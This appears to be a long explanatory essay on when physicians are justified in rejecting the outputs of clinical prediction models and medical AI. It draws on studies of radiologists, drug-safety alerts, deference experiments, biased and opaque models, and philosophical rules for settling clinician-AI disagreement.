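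The teams said they overruled the model because the patient was about to go home, because a central line (a tube into a large vein, and a common source of clots in children) would probably come out within a day, or because another specialist had advised against the drugs. A model working from data already in the record may well lack information about a discharge or line removal planned for the next 24 hours. Both plausibly lower the risk of a clot in hospital, so rejections for these reasons look sensible, although nobody checked whether the discharges and removals took place on time.

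Several teams also worried about bleeding, an objection to the treatment that a team could raise while fully accepting the prediction. Walker and colleagues consider the worry excessive, since earlier research was reassuring and none of the 74 treated patients had a major bleed. But with so few patients, the true rate of major bleeds could still be as high as about 4%, and that risk may not be worth taking to prevent a clot in a child who has a 5% chance of one.

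### Radiologists and AI predictions

Experiments with old cases avoid the problem of missing outcomes. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI system's predictions and sometimes with contextual information about the patient that the AI did not have. The contextual information improved their performance, but the AI's predictions, on average, did not.

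Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated those predictions as independent of their own reading, which amounts to counting some evidence twice, because both came largely from the same image. Unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues recommend giving each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. A revision dated August 2026 repeats the premises of this recommendation.

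Information that the AI lacks improves a radiologist's judgment, as a physician with private information would claim. But the radiologists in the experiment also held on to their own view when they had no such information, which made them less accurate. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a paper on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, likewise finds that people keep some weight on their first assessment even though the AI is often more accurate than they are. The radiology experiment used AI from 2023 or earlier, and radiologists lose more accuracy by neglecting such systems as the systems improve.

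Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed chest X-ray assessments that radiologists made with and without AI. Radiologists who were less accurate on their own gained more from the AI. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely also gained more, presumably because knowing roughly how often they are wrong helps them recognise when to defer to the AI.

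In hospitals, researchers can count how often radiologists reject an AI's finding, but it is harder to judge whether they were right to. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied an AI system that checks lung scans for pulmonary embolism, covering 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists in one American health system. Radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one.

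Radiologists should reject some of these flags. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite pooled results in which AI systems of this type detect 88% of clots and correctly clear 86% of scans without one. Assuming 15 of every 100 scans show a clot, such a system would raise about 13 correct flags and 12 false ones per 100 scans. A radiologist who read every scan correctly would then reject nearly half of the flags. The system in this study was probably more accurate than that; otherwise, its users accepted far too many false flags.

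Radiologists rejected 30% of the positive flags in the first year but only 12% in the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking so carefully, and the figures fit both explanations. Patient mortality stayed about the same after the system was introduced. This is mildly reassuring, but mortality is too broad a measure to show whether particular rejections were right. Individual radiologists continued to differ widely, with some rejecting half of all positive flags and others almost none.

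Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues come closest to scoring individual rejections, by looking at patients who had another scan within 30 days. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice, radiologist and AI agreed that there was no clot in 54% of the later scans. Some of the original clots may have gone by then, because a diagnosis normally leads to treatment, so the 54% can't be read as the radiologists' error rate. Only 3.8% of the patients had a second scan, and physicians presumably chose those who still worried them, so the selective labels problem applies here too.

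When a radiologist had rejected a positive flag, the radiologist and the AI always agreed on the later scan. This could be because the radiologist now reported a clot, which would suggest the rejection was wrong, or because the AI no longer flagged one, which would suggest it was right.

### Alerts that deserve to be ignored

Hospital software has warned physicians about dangerous prescriptions for decades, and physicians dismiss most of the warnings. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites one review in which physicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts, depending on the system, and later reviews with a similar range. It would be alarming if physicians rejected valid predictions at that rate.

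Typical alerts differ from that kind of prediction, though. Many go off whenever a physician prescribes two drugs that appear together on a list, whatever the dose and however long the patient has safely taken both. Suppose an alert goes off for 100 prescriptions, five of which would cause harm. A physician who overrides 90 and heeds the other ten, which include all five harmful ones, has a 90% override rate and has made no dangerous mistake. Another physician could override 90 alerts, including those for all five harmful prescriptions, and the hospital's statistics would show the same rate.

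More recent tools can have the same weakness. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) note in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that clinicians often complain that models that warn of deterioration flag irrelevant patients or ones they are already worried about. Such tools may be most accurate on straightforward cases, where experienced clinicians least need them.

Singh and colleagues distinguish five reasons clinicians override software. A clinician may have information the software lacks, for example that the patient isn't taking a medicine listed in the chart. She may have the same information but interpret it differently. She may agree with the recommendation but have no time to act on it during the visit, or a hospital rule may require something else. She may also lack the skill or confidence to carry it out. For example, a nurse practitioner who has never started a patient on a particular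 heart-failure drug may refer the patient to a cardiologist. The software usually records all five in the same way.

Singh and colleagues based their scheme on practical work in managing chronic disease and have yet to report a test of its predictions. Still, it shows why an override rate alone is nearly useless as a measure of judgment. A low rate is no more reassuring than a high one. They imagine a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations because she accepts nearly everything, and point out that her agreement carries almost no information.

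### When physicians keep to a wrong output

A clinician who defers to a model is dangerous when the output is wrong, and experiments suggest that such clinicians are common. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, recruited physicians online and asked each to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

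In one experiment with 105 physicians, classifying patients as "highly sensitive" did not help predict whether a drug would work. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians still gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, but their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest.

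In another experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 for the two groups, when the correct rating was zero for both. They had accepted a false classification and come to believe in a useless drug, though the outcomes they saw supported neither belief.

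The physicians' own treatment choices limited what they could learn. A physician who treats 89% of 30 "highly sensitive" patients leaves only about three untreated, too few to show much about what happens without the drug. This is a small-scale example of the selective labels problem, which affects any clinician who tries to judge a tool by experience while following its advice.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge a more charitable reading. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to suspect the classification, which many probably assumed somebody had tested. Their training recommends deferring to an established system until there is strong evidence against it, and 60 patients may not have seemed like strong evidence. This justifies their treatment decisions fairly well, but their ratings less well, since they were free to report what they had seen.

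It isn't clear, either, that attributing the classification to an AI mattered. A year earlier, Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among members of the public without attributing the classification to an AI. Among the 105 physicians who tested the working drug, those with a more favourable attitude to AI did not follow the classification significantly more. People may simply find it hard to unlearn a label once a patient has been given it.

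A larger study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Sarah Jabbour, David Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023), tested 457 hospital clinicians in the United States on realistic vignettes about patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without help, they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a reasonably accurate AI raised this by 2.9 percentage points.

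Some of the predictions came from a deliberately biased AI, which might, for example, rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. These biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Half of the clinicians also saw X-rays highlighted to explain each prediction, which could in principle have exposed the bias. With the explanations, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not a significant improvement.

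The harm from the biased AI was about four times the benefit from the standard one. This doesn't show that clinicians prefer bad advice, because a model that is not much better than they are can improve their decisions only a little, while a badly biased one can do a lot of damage. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the clinicians would have done better without AI if more than about one output in five had been as misleading as the biased ones.

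Experiments of this kind can overstate how much physicians defer to AI, because AI tends to make mistakes on hard cases, which physicians also get wrong. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) reports that physicians were much less accurate when the AI's prediction was incorrect, and suggests that they trusted it too much. But they were about as inaccurate on those cases without AI. Jabbour and colleagues avoid this problem by deliberately making the AI wrong.

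Social pressure probably adds to the problem in real hospitals, where a clinician who overrules a tool may have to justify it to colleagues. In *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (2024), a study of AI for checking the position of feeding tubes on X-rays, clinicians said in interviews that junior colleagues might not feel confident enough to overrule what the AI had flagged, and one spoke of needing to be "brave". Requiring physicians to justify every rejection of a model's output, but never an acceptance, would presumably increase this pressure.

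### The average rejection and the well-founded one

Physicians therefore err in both directions. Radiologists give too little weight to a good AI, and hospital clinicians follow a bad one. A single physician could easily make both errors, since good and bad outputs often look alike to her.

When physicians disagree with a valid model, the evidence favours the model on average. Emergency physicians' departures from predicted risk mostly went badly, and radiologists would have done better by giving the AI more weight. The Vanderbilt trial was too small to show whether the refusals were good or bad. A physician who disagrees with a valid output but can't point to anything the model lacks has little reason to expect that she is right.

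These averages, however, combine very different kinds of rejection. Suppose physicians reject a diagnostic model's output 100 times. In ten cases they have important information that the model lacks, and they are right in eight of them. In the other 90 they have only an impression, and they are right in 27. Overall, they are right in 35 cases, and a hospital that saw only this figure might reasonably forbid all rejections. This would improve results in the cases based on impressions, gaining 63 correct diagnoses and losing 27, but in the ten cases where physicians had better information it would lose eight correct diagnoses and gain only two.

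None of the studies above can separate the ten cases from the 90. Mullainathan and Obermeyer did not know why physicians left particular patients untested, and reports of override rates usually lack usable reasons. The Vanderbilt researchers did record reasons, but nine clots among 213 refusals are too few to show which reasons were good. To find out, a hospital would have to record each reason before the outcome was known, then count the outcomes for each type of reason across far more patients.

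A physician also can't conclude from feeling sure that her rejection is one of the ten, since most of the physicians who made the other 90 presumably felt sure too.

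## Does a more accurate model oblige the physician to follow it?

If physicians who overrule a valid model because of an impression usually do worse than the model, perhaps they have a duty to stop. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue for such a duty by comparing the model to a specialist. A general practitioner who is unsure how to read a brain scan should adopt an expert's opinion, because the expert knows more and is right more often. If an AI system outperforms the expert in the same respects, the expert should adopt the system's opinion too.

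Bjerring and Busch are writing about future systems, which they assume will be more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than any physician. They also say that the duty holds only "everything being equal". To apply their argument to one patient today, a physician needs four premises:

1. The model is more accurate than the physician for patients like this one.
2. The model predicts what matters for this decision.
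3. The physician knows nothing relevant that the model lacks.
4. The prediction settles what to do.

If all four are true, the physician should follow the model. A physician who rejects the output has to deny at least one of them, and each denial calls for different evidence. For example, hypothetical Patient B has an 8% risk of alcohol withdrawal, which is above the 5% threshold for preventive care. Her physician can phone the laboratory if he or she thinks it mixed up her blood samples, or ask the patient if he or she thinks she would hate the treatment.

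A physician may know something relevant that the model lacks, but whether that justifies rejecting the model's output depends on how strongly the extra fact predicts the outcome. Bjerring and Busch avoid this problem by assuming that future systems will have more information than even expert physicians, and they acknowledge that the assumption matters. In one study they cite, an AI system that reads eye scans had an error rate of 5.5%, against 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best retina specialists, but the gap between the system and clinicians shrank considerably when the clinicians also had the patients' histories and notes.

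### Patients the model was not tested on

A model can lose much of its accuracy when it moves to another hospital. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which is meant to warn staff that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer reported a c statistic between 0.76 and 0.83. When outside researchers tested it on 38,455 stays at another hospital, they found 0.63. A physician at that hospital who had read only the developer's figures would have trusted the model too much.

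The mismatch can also affect one patient in a hospital where the model generally works. The imaginary withdrawal model is valid for planned surgery, but nobody knows how accurate it is for a man who arrives with a broken hip. Patients with a planned operation have had weeks to cut down on alcohol, while he has had no time to do so. The team could reasonably set aside a 2% output without knowing anything else about him.

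Every patient differs from the test patients in some way, and most of the differences don't matter. A physician who denies that the model is accurate for a particular patient should be able to name the difference and say why it would change the risk. The difference should also be one that other patients share, such as arriving as an emergency, so that the hospital can check whether the model fails for them.

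A model that performs poorly in a new setting may still be more accurate than the physician. The Mayo Clinic algorithm for predicting readmission performed worst on heart transplants, but its c statistic there was still higher than the clinicians' overall c statistic. If the physician has no better estimate, learning that the model is weak should make her less confident in any estimate and more willing to seek further evidence.

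When medical practice has changed since the model was built, the physician can sometimes correct the output instead of rejecting it. By 2011, for example, EuroSCORE's predictions of death after heart surgery averaged about 2.7 times the actual death rate. A surgeon who knew this could have divided every prediction by 2.7, which turns a 10% risk into a little under 4%. The correction is crude, since the model's error may be larger for some patients than for others. But applying it to every patient keeps the surgeon from lowering only the predictions she dislikes.

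Faulty inputs are even easier to deal with. If Patient B's abnormal blood tests belong to someone else, the physician can enter the right ones and run the model again. The output might fall from 8% to 3%, which would match her own judgment. This is the least risky kind of rejection, because the physician corrects a fact and still uses the formula for the estimate.

Correcting an input can sometimes make a model's prediction worse. Suppose a model learned from records in which "no alcohol problem" usually meant that nobody had asked. The few patients with a recorded problem were probably the most severe cases, so the model gives a "yes" a large weight. A physician who asks every patient carefully, and enters "yes" for the milder drinkers she finds, will get predictions for them that are too high. Her data are more accurate than the records, but the model's weights were fitted to the records.

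### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

A model can also accurately predict something other than what the physician needs to know. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer, Sendhil Mullainathan and two colleagues described in *Science* an algorithm that American health systems were using to choose patients for a programme of extra help with complex illnesses. The algorithm predicted what each patient's care would cost, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more to treat.

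The model predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so a Black patient was usually sicker than a White patient with the same score. Among patients whose scores automatically selected them for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients in that group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

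A physician whose very sick Black patient has a low score could accept the score as a forecast of cost but refuse to treat it as a measure of need. She would be right even if she had no unusual information about the patient, because the developers chose to predict cost. Rejecting the score helps her patient, but the same choice gives thousands of others misleading scores, so the better remedy is to train the algorithm to predict illness.

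Predictions of survival can mislead in a similar way because they reflect the care that past patients received. Rich Caruana and colleagues describe a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true because doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. If a hospital had sent these patients home because of their low predicted risk, they would have lost the care that was keeping them alive.

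Before treating someone, a physician needs to know how much difference the treatment will make, and a model can predict the outcome well without predicting that. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) analyse how such a model can harm patients and still look accurate in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics, describes one of their scenarios in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*. A model predicts how long cancer patients will live, and doctors give radiotherapy only to those with a long predicted survival, since the others seem unlikely to live long enough to justify the side effects. But in this scenario the radiotherapy works very well on fast-growing tumours and does nothing for slow-growing ones, so the doctors withhold it from the patients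 it would help and give it to patients who don't benefit.

An invented example shows why nobody might notice the harm. Suppose doctors used to treat everyone, and after six months 40 of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours were alive, compared with 80 of 100 with slow-growing ones. The hospital builds a model from these results and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours. Now only 10 of 100 in that group survive, while the other group still has 80 survivors. The model's c statistic rises from 0.71 to 0.85 because it now separates the two groups better, although 30 more people have died. Its prediction of 40% survival for fast-growing tumours is now too high, but if updated with the new results, the model will predict 10% and look well calibrated again.

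A physician who saw the problem could accept that her patient will probably die within six months if untreated, but reject the conclusion that treatment would be wasted. She would need evidence about how the treatment affects such tumours, ideally from a randomised trial, and the model's accuracy doesn't provide it. The argument is theoretical, so it shows that models can cause this kind of harm but not how often they do. Simpson thinks the NHS does not yet use outcome prediction models very widely.

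### When the model follows the clinician

Yang and colleagues raise a newer problem about the source of a model's accuracy. Hospital records contain both facts about the patient's body and signs of what clinicians already suspect. A physician who fears sepsis orders a blood culture and a lactate test, and these orders enter the record within minutes. A model can learn that patients with such orders often turn out to have sepsis. Its predictions will then be fairly accurate, but partly because a clinician already suspected sepsis.

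In one evaluation, the early Epic model had a c statistic of 0.62 when researchers counted every prediction made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment, the c statistic fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Another study, of about 42.9 million hospital stays, built models using only administrative data and the activity of the care team, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes. Their performance came close to that published for models that use the full record.

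The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 is an inexact measure of how much the model's accuracy depended on clinicians because, as Yang and colleagues point out, leaving out the later predictions also changes which patients and outcomes are compared. The criticism also applies less to some models than to others. An updated version of the Epic model had a c statistic of 0.82 to 0.92, which fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90 when researchers stopped counting predictions at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

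It matters to a physician whether the warning came before or after her own suspicion. Suppose she orders a lactate test at ten o'clock because a patient looks grey, and the model flags him at eleven. If the flag is based largely on her order, it adds little to what she already thought. If she then examines him, gets a normal result and changes her mind, she can set the flag aside more easily than one that appeared before anyone was worried. A low score before anyone has ordered anything may also be less reassuring than the model's published accuracy suggests.

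This is a reason for caution with models that use clinicians' orders as inputs, but not for rejecting a score calculated from age, blood pressure and a scan that every patient gets.

### What the patient wants

Even if the model is accurate for this patient, predicts the right thing and has all the relevant facts, the physician may have good reason to reject the treatment it supports. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, imagines a patient, Hannah, who would find a certain treatment very bad because it would stop her doing something she greatly values. A conclusion about what to do for Hannah needs a premise about her values, which no prediction contains, however accurate.

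Harm from the treatment enters in the same way, by moving the treatment threshold. The ordinary 5% threshold for preventive care implies 19 units of benefit for each unit of harm. Now suppose Patient B has a lung disease that makes sedatives three times as harmful to her. Her threshold becomes 3 / (19 + 3), or about 14%. Her 8% risk is above the ordinary threshold and below her own, so her physician could accept the 8% completely and still withhold the drugs. (He could still watch her more closely, which carries no such risk.)

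Patients may also object to the model itself. Bjerring and Busch mention the view that patients have a right to withdraw from AI-assisted diagnosis and treatment. On that view, a physician could set an output aside simply because the patient asked her to.

Physicians can abuse this kind of argument, because they can describe almost any rejection as respect for the patient's values. The physician has to find out what the patient values and not substitute her own fear of causing a bleed. The patient also needs to hear the prediction. If a physician privately lowers an 8% risk to "probably fine" because she thinks the patient would rather avoid treatment, the patient can't weigh the risk herself.

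### Rules for settling a disagreement

Physicians might prefer to follow a rule rather than examine premises, and several writers have proposed rules. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) sort the proposals into deferring to the AI, overruling it and asking for a second opinion. They think each is sometimes appropriate but none works as a general rule.

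Bjerring and Busch are the clearest advocates of deference, though they also think it has a serious drawback, because a physician who follows a system she can't explain will struggle to deliberate with her patient. Pozzi and colleagues also count Grote and Berens (2020) as advocates. In *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Grote and Berens discuss a dermatologist and an algorithm that disagree about a possible skin cancer with similar confidence. They say that deferring "would seem like a reasonable choice", since the algorithm probably learned from the opinions of several experts. The dermatologist is roughly in the position of someone outvoted by a panel of colleagues. But the paper's main claim is that such algorithms bring losses as well as gains, so it would be unfair to present Grote and Berens as recommending deference in every case.

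Pozzi and colleagues object that deference treats the AI as an authority in the philosopher Arnon Keren's strong sense. Such an authority gives people reason to disregard their other evidence as well as to believe its claims. This is a good objection to a physician who stops thinking once she sees the output. It has less force against one who treats the output as strong evidence and departs from it only when she has substantial evidence against it. She will still follow a good model nearly all the time.

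They also call claims about the accuracy of medical AI "over-inflated". This objection is less convincing than it was a few years ago, because AI systems now regularly outperform physicians on written cases. Advocates of deference also only need the model to be better at the task in question.

Official guidelines tend to let clinicians overrule a model. The European Union's AI Act says that people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association have published similar principles. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) gives the usual reason. It holds that only a moral agent can be accountable, so a tool with no capacity for ethical judgment can't take over a clinician's accountability.

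A physician who follows a model can still be accountable for the decision, just as she is when she follows a laboratory result. The guidelines therefore give her the power to decide without telling her what to decide. Pozzi and colleagues complain that phrases such as "when necessary" don't help her choose, and that a physician who simply dislikes algorithms could use this power to discard good advice. They know of few documented cases in medicine, so they illustrate the harm with a 2015 rollercoaster accident at the Alton Towers theme park, where five people were seriously injured after someone overruled the ride's computerised safety system.

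Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement". The physician can go ahead if the AI agrees with their initial diagnosis, but must ask another physician if it contradicts that diagnosis. Their reason is that two physicians can explain their thinking to each other and share responsibility for the result, while an AI can do neither.

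The rule works only if the physician commits to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a short summary of the proposal, Kempt and Nagel worry that physicians will look at the AI's diagnosis and then construct their own to match. They suggest a system that responds only after the physician has entered a diagnosis.

A second physician is most useful when the disagreement is about something both physicians can examine, such as a shadow on a scan that the first may have missed. A second opinion on a forecast may be worth very little. The transplant clinicians in the Mayo Clinic study agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict, so asking a colleague there would hardly have helped a physician decide whether to trust the model's more accurate forecast.

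Jongsma and Sand, in a reply to Kempt and Nagel, question why agreement should need no further justification. The physician and the AI may agree for different reasons and both be wrong. Pozzi and colleagues cite researchers who call this "false confirmation" and fear that it makes physicians too sure of themselves. The sepsis model is a good example, since a model that uses a physician's orders as input will tend to confirm her suspicions. But checking every agreement would take far more work than checking disagreements, so a hospital might reasonably check only a sample of them.

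Some patients doubt that an AI can provide a second opinion. In the interview study *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, some participants accepted that it could, but others strongly disagreed. One man compared an AI's output to the data a cardiologist gets from a heart monitor or a blood test. He thought a second opinion had to come from another person who had looked at the same data.

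### A small clot and a history of bleeding

Pozzi and colleagues test the rules on an invented case. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and has bled from the gut in the past. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism in a minor branch of the lung's arteries.

The hospital uses an imaginary AI system called PE-TER, which recommends treatments for pulmonary embolism. It has been in routine use for more than five years, and its recommendations are about as good as physicians'. For this patient it recommends a full dose of anticoagulants, drugs that stop clots from growing but make bleeding more likely. Dr Parker, an experienced physician, would give no drugs and watch the patient closely. The patient is stable and fears anticoagulants after bad experiences with them.

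The medical evidence doesn't settle the matter. Untreated pulmonary embolism can kill up to 30% of patients, but clots as small as this one may not always need treatment, especially in someone likely to bleed. Clinical guidelines leave the choice to the physician.

Pozzi and colleagues use the case of Dr Parker and PE-TER to argue against deference, but PE-TER is only about as good as a physician, so the argument for deferring to a more accurate model doesn't apply to it. A harder case would involve a system that clearly outperforms physicians. Even then, Dr Parker would have several things to check.

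The physician should first ask which patients PE-TER is comparing hers with. Pozzi and colleagues say it compares this patient with others who were stable and generally healthy, and who did best on a full dose. A person with kidney disease and a history of bleeding isn't generally healthy, so the comparison may be wrong. This objection fails if PE-TER has the patient's history and a good record with similar patients. She should also ask what "did best" means, because a system that counts only new clots will recommend more anticoagulants than one that also counts bleeds.

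The right treatment also depends on the patient's wishes and the risk of harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4 in 100 patients with a clot like this will have a dangerous second clot if untreated, and that a full dose prevents three of the four. The dose causes one serious bleed per 100 ordinary patients, but five per 100 patients with this history. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, a full dose is right for ordinary patients and wrong for this one. If the patient thinks a clot is twice as bad as a bleed, the three prevented clots count as much as six bleeds, and a full dose is slightly better than none. Dr Parker and PE-TER could agree on all these numbers and still recommend different treatments.

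Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the disagreement might lead Dr Parker to prescribe a short course of anticoagulants, which carries less risk of bleeding. She would then be using PE-TER's output without following it. Suppose a short course prevents two clots and causes two bleeds. It is the best of the three options for the patient who thinks clots are twice as bad as bleeds, but no better than watching for one who thinks them equally bad. If it prevented only one clot and caused three bleeds, it would be the worst option even for the patient who most fears clots. A compromise is worth choosing if its results are good, and lying between two recommendations is no evidence that they are.

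The second-opinion rule works better in this case than Pozzi and colleagues suggest. They object that an embolism has to be treated promptly and that the second physician might recommend a third treatment. But the patient is stable, and Dr Parker's own plan is to wait and watch, so she probably has time to phone a specialist in blood clots. The specialist may know how often people with this history bleed, which is the number that matters most.

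Pozzi and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not adopt a standard protocol for all disagreements, because the causes vary too much and the physician and the model may both be wrong, or both be right for different reasons. They recommend responses such as repeating a test, gathering more evidence, changing a dose or referring the patient to another specialist. This is sensible advice for Dr Parker, who has several good reasons to hesitate. It is less helpful for a physician who has only a feeling, because she could take it as permission to do what she already intended. A hospital can avoid a fixed rule about when to follow the model and still expect her to say which premise she thinks is false.

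### Whether a black box can be rejected as such

Many of the most accurate models are *opaque*, meaning that not even their designers can follow how they get from a patient's data to an output. Some physicians think this alone entitles them to reject an output. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) describes the best-known reply, by the philosopher Alex John London. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that they still don't know why lithium stabilises mood. London thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than about whether their doctor can explain it. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is proof that it benefits patients in some other way.

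Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that evidence of an algorithm's reliability is enough to justify believing its output, even without an explanation. Suppose an algorithm classifies a mole as a melanoma, and a second program shows which features of the mole led to that result. The physician understands the second program no better than the first, so she needs some reason to believe that its explanations are correct. If her reason is that the program has proved reliable, she could have accepted the algorithm's output on the same basis. Durán and Jongsma deny that evidence of reliability is enough to justify acting on an output, because the physician still has to work out what is desirable for the patient.

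*The Allure of Simplicity* calls this kind of reasoning a consistency argument, because it asks doctors to judge models by the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. But doctors accept lithium because trials showed that patients who took it did better, whereas developers often show only that a model predicts accurately. Hatherley and colleagues stress that accurate predictions don't guarantee better health. In the Vanderbilt trial of blood clots in children, for example, the model was fairly good but brought no benefit. Applied consistently, London's argument supports deferring to opaque models that have improved patients' health in trials, but gives much weaker support for deferring to other opaque models.

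Holm defends the opposite view, at least for decisions that physicians and patients are supposed to make together. In an example he takes from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts the removal of both breasts first. Her physician can tell her about the side effects and that the system is very accurate, but not why the system predicts better results from this operation than from the alternatives. Holm thinks the patient can't make an informed choice without that explanation.

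The woman needs reasons, but they don't have to explain how the system works internally. If the physician could say how many women with similar records were alive after ten years with each treatment, and how they felt about their treatment afterwards, she would have most of what she needs to decide. A ranking gives her much less, because someone has already combined survival, side effects and quality of life, and she can't see how much weight each received. Opacity is therefore a better reason to question a recommendation than to question a probability. A physician can explain what an 8% risk means, and help a patient decide what to do about it, without knowing how a neural network calculated it.

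Explanations that a second program adds afterwards may not help much. Holm acknowledges that a heat map on a lung image shows where the important area is but leaves the physician to guess what is important about it. The physician will probably guess whatever she had already noticed. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions. That may be true of some explanations, but in the *JAMA* experiment, highlighted X-rays did not significantly protect hospital clinicians from a biased AI.

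Hatherley and colleagues make the more practical argument that physicians might ignore models they don't understand. Suppose an opaque model is right in 90% of cases, a simpler one in 85%, and physicians alone in 75%. If physicians follow the opaque model half the time, regardless of the case, and otherwise trust their own judgment, they will be right in 82.5% of cases. If they follow the simpler model 90% of the time, they will be right in 84%. A hospital choosing between the two should then buy the simpler one. But this doesn't justify ignoring the opaque model, since physicians would be right in 90% of cases if they always followed it.

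Opacity does make other faults harder to find. Anyone who can see that a pneumonia model assigns a lower risk to patients with asthma will ask why, and will soon discover that intensive care improved their outcomes. In an opaque model, the same fault might go unnoticed until it harmed patients. Hospitals therefore have good reason to test opaque models more thoroughly, and physicians have good reason to suspect more readily that such a model doesn't suit an unusual patient. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

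A physician who rejects an output only because the model is opaque has to rely on something else, usually her own judgment. Hatherley and colleagues report other writers' point that people are often mistaken about their own reasoning and invent explanations for it afterwards. If she can't explain her judgment either, the patient is no better informed, and her estimate is probably less accurate than the model's.

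## How strong must a fact unknown to the model be?

A physician's best reason to reject a valid output is that she knows a fact about the patient that is not among the model's inputs. Paul Meehl gave the standard example in his 1954 book. In Recht's retelling, an actuarial table predicts that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema, because he goes on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should put his chance of going near zero. Psychologists still use the term *broken-leg case* for a rare, decisive fact that the formula leaves out.

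Meehl didn't think the broken-leg example gave clinicians much freedom to overrule a formula. A broken leg is a plain fact that anyone can check, it almost always keeps people at home, and the explanation doesn't depend on a doubtful theory. A psychologist who expects the professor to stay in because he seemed withdrawn on Thursday has none of these grounds for confidence. *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, 1989) argues that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones.

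Suppose that 50 unusual facts could make a physician doubt an output, and that each occurs in 2% of patients, independently of the others. Then 64% of patients have at least one. A physician who looks for something unusual about her patient will usually find it, so finding something unusual is not a reason to reject the output.

Rarity also explains why a good formula can lack a decisive fact. If people like Glotz had a newly broken leg on 20 of every 10,000 Fridays, a statistician with records of 500 Fridays would expect to see one case, too few to estimate a weight for broken legs. Adding them to the formula would change only 20 predictions in 10,000, so the formula would be almost as accurate without them.

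A physician needs a fact strong enough to change what she should do, but it doesn't always have to be as decisive as a broken leg. How strong it must be depends on how close the model's prediction already is to the treatment threshold.

### The likelihood-ratio rule

The calculation is easier with odds than with probabilities. A risk of 2% means that 2 patients have the event for every 98 who don't, so the odds are 2/98. A new fact changes the odds by simple multiplication:

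new odds = model's odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how common the fact is among patients who will have the event, divided by how common it is among those who won't. Here, both groups must have the same model inputs. A ratio above 1 raises the risk, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

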